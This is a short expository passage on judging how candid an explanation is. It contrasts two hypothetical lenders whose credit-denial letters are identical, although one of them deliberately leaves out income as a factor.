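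An explanation's candour can't be judged from its text alone. Suppose two lenders use the same rule and send the same sentence about short job tenure to identical applicants. The first always reports the factor with the largest attribution, which was tenure in the comparison it chose. The second had planned to mention income too, but removed it from all its letters because applicants who read about income tended to complain. An evaluator who saw only the letters would rightly give both the same marks for accuracy and completeness. An applicant who knew how the second lender wrote its letters would have good reason to ask what else it had left out.
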